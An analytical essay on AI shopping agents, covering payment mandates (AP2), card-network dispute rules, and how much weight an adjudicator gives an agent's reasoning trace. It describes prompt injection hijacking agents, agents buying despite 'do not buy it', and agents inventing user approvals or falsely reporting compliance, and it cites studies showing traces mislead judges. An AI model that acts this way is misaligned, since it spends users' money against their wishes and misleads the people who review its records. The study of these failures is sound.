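Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes for Mastercard that Verifiable Intent "captures the consumer's specific instructions" and gives everyone a clear audit trail in a dispute. In the specification itself, though, software enforces limits such as the amount and the shop, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context". If the user asked for a blue shirt and the agent bought a red one, the record might reveal the mistake afterwards, but these fields wouldn't stop the order. Mastercard also leaves dispute resolution outside the specification.

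### Where would "do not buy it" go?

AP2 has no standard field for a ban on buying. Its limits describe what an acceptable purchase looks like, so the simplest way for a user who only wants a search to record the ban is to sign no mandate. At the checkout, the shop would ask for a checkout mandate and the credential provider for a payment mandate, and the agent would have neither. Both companies would then have to refuse the order, even if the model had lost or ignored the words "do not buy it".

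This protection fails if the agent has an older mandate that covers the purchase. Suppose the user signed one last week for a shirt under $30 from the same shop, then changed their mind and asked only for a search. AP2 lets the agent choose which mandate to present. To reduce this risk, the specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates.

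The shop also might not use mandates. In Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 works with, mandates apply only if the shop and the agent's platform both support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. A shop that doesn't support them can return an error, and AP2 lets the agent respond by falling back on a checkout not designed for agents. That could be the same checkout where the shirt agent's access token worked.

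Mastercard's merchant guide also bars agents from paying with cards that a customer has saved in an account with the shop, even after logging in, because the bank couldn't tell that an agent was buying. Operator bought the eggs with a saved card, so a shop that enforced this rule would have refused the order. But the shop has to notice that an agent is buying, which is difficult if the agent uses the customer's login in an ordinary browser.

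Luitel's version would state the ban explicitly. AP2 allows new types of limit, so a provider could create one called "search only". A shop that didn't recognize the limit would still have to refuse the order, because unknown limits count as failed. But this would work only if the agent presented the record, and an agent about to disobey might not present it. Shops would therefore need to ask for the current task's record before every order.

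Telling the shop the limit could also change the legal position. Unlike the sellers in the fuel-card case, a shop that received a $30 limit and accepted a $90 order couldn't argue that it didn't know the limit.

### Turning a sentence into fields

The agent drafts the mandate, so it can misread the request at that stage too. It can get even a simple price limit wrong. AP2 defines the limit on a payment as a whole number of cents, so $30 is 3000. However, one example in its documentation has 100.50 in that field. An agent that entered 30 for a $30 limit would set it at 30 cents, and the purchase would fail, while one that entered 30000 would set it at $300.

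Some requests don't fit the standard fields. AP2 limits items using a list of product identifiers, so the agent has to search before it can propose a limit. For "a plain shirt that would suit an interview", the list would already reflect the agent's judgement about which shirts qualify.

The main advantage of a mandate is that it lets the user see a misreading before paying for it. In the Lisbon case, an agent that took "finalize the hotel" to mean "pay" would have to show the user an order with a total, and a user who only wanted to choose a hotel could refuse it. The example order in AP2's documentation includes the shop's return policy, so a hotel could show a non-refundable rate in the same place.

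Neither AP2 mandate has a standard field for the user's sentence, and the protocol is meant to keep the content of users' prompts private. The provider could store the sentence and link it to the mandate with a hash.

### Do people read what they approve?

A mandate is good evidence of a user's wishes only if the user read it, and people often pay little attention to screens that ask for their approval. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Of the people surveyed, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

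An experiment by AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues (2008) used a task closer to approving a purchase. Participants made transfers at a simulated online bank, which texted them the details to confirm. Many confirmed a transfer even though the account number in the text differed from the one they had entered, and small differences were harder to notice than large ones. A user could similarly miss one wrong digit in a price.

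People may read even less when they see many requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. People who almost always say yes have little reason to read closely, though the figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests may have been reasonable.

Screen design seems to affect how often people click through a warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, so design may not explain the whole gap.

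None of these studies tested a payment mandate, and people may be more careful when a screen shows a price. Still, the results make it risky to treat an approval as proof that the user wanted every item on the screen. An approval is much better evidence of what the user authorised than of what they wanted. A provider could make it better evidence of the user's wishes by putting unusual terms first and asking about them separately. For example, a user who has to tap "non-refundable" before paying is more likely to have noticed that term.

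### Limits that leave the choice to the agent

Requiring approval for every purchase also defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, still requires a person to approve each purchase its agents make (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). Because an agent that must always ask is only "a faster checkout button", Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should.

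If the record sets only limits, the user depends on the agent's judgement within them. Wagman imagines a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an airline's counteroffer that drops the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. The signatures would all be valid, but they would not show whether the agent had understood what the family wanted.

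AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* acknowledges that an agent may fail to make the best choice, but says the user's limits cap the financial damage. This cap is useful because a $5,000 limit prevents the agent from booking a $12,000 holiday, but it doesn't ensure that the agent books the holiday the user wanted.

Wagman would add the user's priorities to the mandate, along with the compromises they would accept and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Software could check that condition if airlines and hotels marked their orders as refundable or not. Another example from the AP2 documentation, a request for concert tickets "close to the main stage", would be harder to check. A seating plan might help, but someone would have to decide what counts as close. Extra conditions also make the approval screen longer, so people may read less of it.

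Resolving a dispute over a choice within the limits will therefore still depend on the conversation, and perhaps on the agent's reasoning. The mandate narrows the dispute by establishing how much the agent was allowed to spend and where.

### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

A signature can be genuine even if someone deceived the user or the agent. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a page or in a message gives a model new instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and keeps the user's signing key away from the model.

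This stops a hijacked agent from forging the user's approval, but the agent can still ask the user to approve a bad purchase. Suppose a malicious page tricks the agent into choosing a poor-quality shirt as the best match. The agent puts the shirt in a mandate, and the user approves it because they trust the agent's search. With an open mandate, the agent could buy the same shirt without showing it to the user, as long as the item and price were within the limits. The shop's signature wouldn't prevent either purchase, because it proves only that the shop made the offer.

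A hijacked agent might also try to use one open mandate for several orders. AP2 requires the agent to wait for a receipt rejecting the previous order before it signs another. Ordinary code in the agent's own software is supposed to enforce this. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject duplicates too, but they don't have to.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which analyzed an earlier version of the protocol, identified forged mandates and coerced agents as weaknesses. One of its remedies was to keep signing keys in secure hardware. That makes a key harder to steal, but it doesn't help if a thief has the user's unlocked phone, or if the user approves a purchase because the agent told them something false.

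### What banks accept, and who covers mistakes

Card networks have only begun to adapt their dispute rules to agents. Visa released a framework for agentic payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). According to *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a newsletter from the web-agent company TinyFish, the rules make cardholders responsible for an agent's purchase as though they had made it themselves, and a cardholder who denies making the purchase uses the same dispute category as for any other online order.

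According to TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, Visa also requires "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and requires order confirmations to be stored for 120 days. The instructions could be useful evidence of what the user authorised. The storage period is shorter than the roughly six months a billing dispute can take in the United States.

Most of the evidence that merchants can use comes from rules for human shoppers. TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec* lists what Visa accepts when a customer disputes an online purchase:

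- proof that the merchant verified the cardholder's identity
- proof of delivery to a verified address
- proof that the device and card match those in an earlier purchase that the customer didn't dispute

Mastercard's rules call for records such as signed receipts and proof of authentication. Visa says that since April 2026, merchants have been able to send banks its standard package of matching evidence through a service called Order Insight.

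In the shirt case, this evidence doesn't show who decided to buy. The buyer's identity and address are genuine, and they may have bought from the shop before. Matching devices could mislead, because an agent that runs on its provider's servers might look like the same device for many customers. If the agent runs on the buyer's own laptop, the match is real, but the agent may still have made the decision. A mandate would be more relevant, and so would the extra evidence on agents' orders that Shopify announced in November. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) itself lists intent, authorisation and the allocation of liability among areas where payment infrastructure still has to evolve.

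American Express has gone further in protecting its customers by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, The Paypers reports. The promise came with a set of developer tools launched in April 2026. Cardholders use the company's app to link a card to an agent and see their outstanding purchase requests, and American Express records and checks what they intend to buy. Because it is both the card issuer and the network, it can compare that record with the charge without asking another bank.

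The shirt buyer would benefit only if their agent was registered. The promise would be easiest to apply to a clear mistake, such as an order for 11 shirts when the recorded request was for one. If the agent bought one shirt that the user disliked, someone would have to decide whether that was an error.

Visa's position is less clear. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), an article from a dispute-management vendor, claims that Visa's zero-liability guarantee for unauthorised charges covers purchases by agents. This could be consistent with the rule TinyFish describes if the guarantee protects people from a thief's agent but leaves them responsible for what their own agent buys. The shirt buyer falls between these cases because they chose the agent but told it not to buy.

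## How much weight should an adjudicator give the reasoning?

An adjudicator may have a genuine and complete log and still not know how far to believe the agent's reasoning. Experiments suggest that readers are bad at finding the sentence that led to the agent's decision, though most people would probably look for it, as they would in a colleague's notes.

### Can readers find the steps that mattered?

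In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) used traces from two reasoning models on school maths problems. They deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model regenerate a later step. If the step's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Then 80 people read the traces and tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed a given step. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and people who took longer did no better. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

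In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, a later step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The researchers changed that step by deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not the sentence restating the problem, which looks like the obvious source. Similarly, the line a lawyer would quote from the shirt agent's trace might have had less effect than the filler around it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a study from September, measured how much each step changes the likely outcome. They stopped a trace at a given point, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the next step included. The importance of step $a$, after the text $s$, is the difference:

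$$A(s,a) = P(\text{same answer} \mid s, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid s)$$

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two similarly worded doubts about whether it had made a mistake. The first didn't change the chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because the model had found a sign error. In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points.

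The researchers then asked language models to pick out those steps from the text. The best model without training for the task scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Models that the researchers trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right. This is slightly encouraging for disputes, which usually follow a bad result. However, wrong answers often depended on the step that announced the answer, and such steps are easy to spot.

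Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one step that mattered to the answer. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, so the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. An agent may settle on the meaning of a word like "finalize" in the same way.

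Both studies used mostly maths problems and models that anyone can download. A necessary step also gets no credit under the measure if the model was almost certain to write it anyway. A sentence can therefore score low and still accurately show how the agent interpreted the request.

### Does wrong reasoning persuade people?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with 25 people in each group. Those who saw the full reasoning trace accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Those who saw a summary of the reasoning accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong, so the summary didn't make them better at judging which answers were correct.

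People can be persuaded even on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. Average ratings rose when a model had written an argument for the answer and fell when it had written one against it.

Superficial features of an explanation can persuade people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that whether an AI explanation contained quotations predicted people's choice of explanation 70% of the time. How well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was a better guide to whether the answer was right. A trace that quotes the user's word "finalize" may therefore look better supported than it is.

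Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless participants learned the correct answers. Adjudicators rarely find out what the user wanted.

Model judges have similar weaknesses. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave judges a set of factual answers, only 23.2% of which were right. A weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of them when given only the answers and 88.0% when also given the reasoning. A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, found errors in the reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. But when a stronger model had written the reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers than before.

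An adjudicator who uses a model to review a log should also keep the parties' comments out of what the model sees. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools for checking an agent's work, along with one false note attributed to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had gathered decisive evidence itself. A provider's cover note saying "our compliance team has confirmed the approval" could have the same effect.

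The most useful result for weighing a trace comes from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen models judged answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. When they saw the reasoning, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 42.4% to 28.6%, and the share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 11.7%. On average, the explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell right from wrong. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't follow this pattern in the main test.

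### How much does one sentence change the odds?

Text that would appear whether or not a claim is true can't help anyone decide the claim, however convincing it sounds. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio. For a sentence in a trace, it is how much likelier the sentence is if the user authorised the act than if the user didn't:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{authorised})}{P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{not authorised})}$$

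The adjudicator starts with the odds that the rest of the evidence supports and multiplies them by this ratio.

Suppose the trace contains "the user approved this" and the other evidence is evenly balanced. If the agent writes such a sentence in 90% of authorised cases and 26% of unauthorised ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.5. The odds of authorisation then rise from even to about 3.5 to 1, a probability of about 78%. If the agent writes the sentence in 70% of unauthorised cases, the ratio is only about 1.3 and the probability is about 56%.

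| Probability of authorisation on the other evidence | After the sentence, if it appears in 26% of unauthorised cases | After the sentence, if it appears in 70% of unauthorised cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 6% |
| 20% | 46% | 24% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 80% | 93% | 84% |

These figures are illustrative, and the 90% is invented. The 26% is Fayyazi and colleagues' rate of false justifications before forbidden changes, and the 70% is their rate of false reports after late requests for permission. Neither rate comes from reasoning traces, and both depend heavily on the model. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), for example, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of its 20 violations, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so after none of its 10.

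In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof wins if its account is more likely than not. So even 56% would be enough for the provider if everything else were exactly balanced, but it seldom is. If the user's last message was "do not buy it", the probability that the user authorised the purchase might start at 5%, and the sentence in the trace would raise it to 15% at most.

A trace that doesn't mention approval can also be evidence. Under the first set of assumptions, it would lower the probability of authorisation from 50% to about 12%, a bigger change than a mention of approval would make. That result depends on the invented figure of 90% for how often the agent mentions approval in authorised cases. If the agent mentioned approval in only 30% of authorised cases and 10% of unauthorised ones, the lack of a mention would lower the probability only slightly.

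A provider that wants a court to rely on its traces could measure these rates by running the same version of the agent on many test purchases, some with approval and some without, and counting how often the sentence appears in each group. The test purchases would have to resemble the disputed one, because an agent might rarely invent an approval in a short task but often do so after compaction.

### Why the trace and the report are not two witnesses

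Suppose the agent's report also contains the sentence "You approved this purchase." An adjudicator might treat the trace and the report as two sources that agree, and multiply the ratio of 3.5 by itself. The result is about 12, which raises the probability from 78% to 92%.

That calculation would be right only if, once the truth about the approval is fixed, the trace had no bearing on what the report contains. In fact the same model writes both, and it usually has the trace, or the same mistaken summary of the conversation, in front of it when it writes the report. The correct multiplier for the report is

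$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{trace, authorised})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{trace, not authorised})}$$

Suppose that once the trace mentions an approval, the report repeats it in 95% of authorised cases and 90% of unauthorised ones. The report then multiplies the odds of authorisation by only about 1.06, which raises the probability from 78% to 79%. A reasoning summary adds just as little evidence, even if a different model wrote it, because that model worked from the trace.

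Human witnesses can share a source too. In a lecture to commercial barristers, *Judging Truth from Memory*, the English appeal judge Popplewell (2023) warned that one mistaken document can shape several people's memories. He told judges to be wary of a "numbers game", because five witnesses who contradict one aren't necessarily right.

Disagreement between the trace and the report can be more informative than agreement. If an agent notes a broken rule in its trace but reports full compliance, the adjudicator has a reason to distrust the report. To show convincingly that the user authorised a purchase, the provider needs a record that didn't come from the agent, such as an approval that the payment service collected directly from the user. If such a record existed for 95% of authorised purchases and 1% of unauthorised ones, its likelihood ratio would be 95, making it far stronger evidence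 than anything the agent wrote.

### Who offers the text, and to prove what?

Suppose the trace contains "the user said not to buy, but stock is low", and the shirt buyer cites it against the operator. The sentence is strong evidence that the agent still had the instruction, especially because the operator had no reason to want it in its log. But the instruction could have come from an old stored note, so the adjudicator should still look for the user's message.

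A logged sentence such as "The user approved this" helps the company whose software produced and stored it. The agent might write it because the user did approve, because the agent misread the user, or because training rewarded the agent for sounding careful. The company should therefore have to point to the approval itself, which would leave the adjudicator little need for the sentence. If there was no approval, the sentence may become evidence for the user.

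| Text in the trace | Who offers it | What it is meant to prove | Reasonable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user said not to buy, but stock is low" | User | The agent still had the instruction | High, especially if the user's message is in the log |
| The same text | User | Low stock caused the purchase | Moderate, because the stated reason may not be the real one |
| "The user approved this" | Operator | The user approved | Low without a separate record of approval |
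| The same text | Operator | The agent took the user to have approved | Moderate, and higher if the log shows which message it relied on |
| The same text | User | The agent invented an approval | High, if the log is complete and contains no approval |

How the adjudicator got the trace also matters, because an operator may hold traces of several similar runs and offer only the one that helps its case. If a user obtained the trace and the rest of the run through a court order, the operator did not select it in this way.

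English judges make a similar distinction between documents. *The importance of contemporary documents*, a guide from the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes the Court of Appeal in *Simetra v Ikon* (2019), which gave particular weight to a party's internal emails and messages because people tend to write them when their "guard is down". The guide also warns that someone who realises they are at fault can start writing a self-serving record almost at once. It suggests asking whether the author wrote the record before its importance was clear, whether it served the author's interests, and whether someone could have persuaded the author to record something inaccurate.

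A trace passes the first test if the agent wrote it before any complaint. The second test has to be applied to each sentence separately, as with the ban and the approval. The third matters more for an agent than for most employees, because an operator's standing instruction, such as "assume the user has consented", could put the approval into every trace. Hidden text on a shop's page could do the same. The adjudicator should therefore see the operator's instructions and the shop's pages along with the trace.

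### Should the log outweigh the user's memory?

A user may testify months later that they never wanted the purchase. The leading English discussion of conflicts between memory and documents is *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a High Court case about investment advice. The judge, George Leggatt, wrote that people overestimate how reliable memory is and wrongly treat vividness and confidence as signs of accuracy. Memories change each time people recall them, and preparing for a trial changes them further. He thought it best for judges in commercial cases to place "little if any reliance at all" on what witnesses remember of conversations, and to base findings on documents and on known or probable facts. In his view, testimony is useful mainly because cross-examination can test the documents.

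Leggatt considered memory especially unreliable about past beliefs, because people revise their memories of them to fit what they believe now. This is a problem for a user's account of what they wanted. Someone annoyed by a $31 charge for eggs may sincerely remember a firm intention not to buy, even if they hadn't thought about it at the time. Their original messages are better evidence than that memory.

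It doesn't follow that the trace is better evidence too. One of the disputed documents in *Gestmin* was a statement of investment objectives, signed by the person who later said it didn't reflect his thinking. A user's message, or an order they approved on a screen, is like that statement. The trace is more like a note about the user that the other side wrote and the user never saw.

In *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust* (2019), an English medical case, a mother said she had chosen a caesarean, while a doctor's signed note recorded a booking to induce labour. The hospital relied on *Gestmin*. According to 1COR QMLR's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019), Judge Gore replied that *Gestmin* laid down no legal principle, that its remarks on memory didn't rest on expert evidence in the case, and that the person disowning the documents in *Gestmin*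 had signed them. He still rejected the parents' account, but only after weighing all the evidence and giving his reasons.

The Court of Appeal approved his caution in *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute over who wrote the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge had dismissed much of Julia Kogan's evidence as "vague and rambling", according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Witness statements and the fallibility of memory*. The appeal judges held that a court must consider all the evidence, even though memory is unreliable, and must explain why it disbelieves sworn testimony.

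Popplewell objects that documents can contain the same errors as memories. People who expect agreement tend to hear ambiguous words as agreement, and a note made the same afternoon will include the mistake. The wording of a request for a note can also affect what it records. An employee told to write up "the meeting this morning in which the other side gave their agreement" will probably record an agreement. A harness that has the model fill in a field called "user consent confirmed" may similarly lead the model to record consent. Popplewell also thinks that memory is generally accurate and that courts have gone too far in discounting it.

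Research on forgetting suggests that early accounts deserve more weight than late ones. Popplewell describes a ten-year survey of people's memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which most of the forgetting happened within the first year. So a complaint the shirt buyer makes on the day of the charge is better evidence than the buyer's testimony a year later, although both come after the buyer had a reason to complain.

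The adjudicator should probably read the user's messages and the outside records and form a provisional view before opening the trace. English courts already prefer to consider documents before assessing witnesses. In *Dutta v General Medical Council* (2020), as 33 Bedford Row explains, a judge criticised a tribunal for deciding whether it believed a patient before it turned to the documents. This order may not fully protect a reader from fluent reasoning. Cai and colleagues had model judges work out their own answer before seeing the explanation, and this gave only limited protection.

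The hardest case is when the original messages are missing. Suppose the user remembers typing "do not buy it", and the trace contains "the user approved this". The trace dates from the time of the purchase, which may count in its favour under *Gestmin*, but it is still the agent's account of someone else's words. The adjudicator can ask whether the trace quotes the approval, whether the user complained before seeing the log, and who was responsible for keeping the messages. In *Wetton v Ahmed* (2011), the Court of Appeal said that a judge may draw inferences when a document that should exist is missing and the party relying on the matching oral evidence is responsible for its absence. By the same reasoning, an operator that kept the trace but lost the conversation would have a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt.
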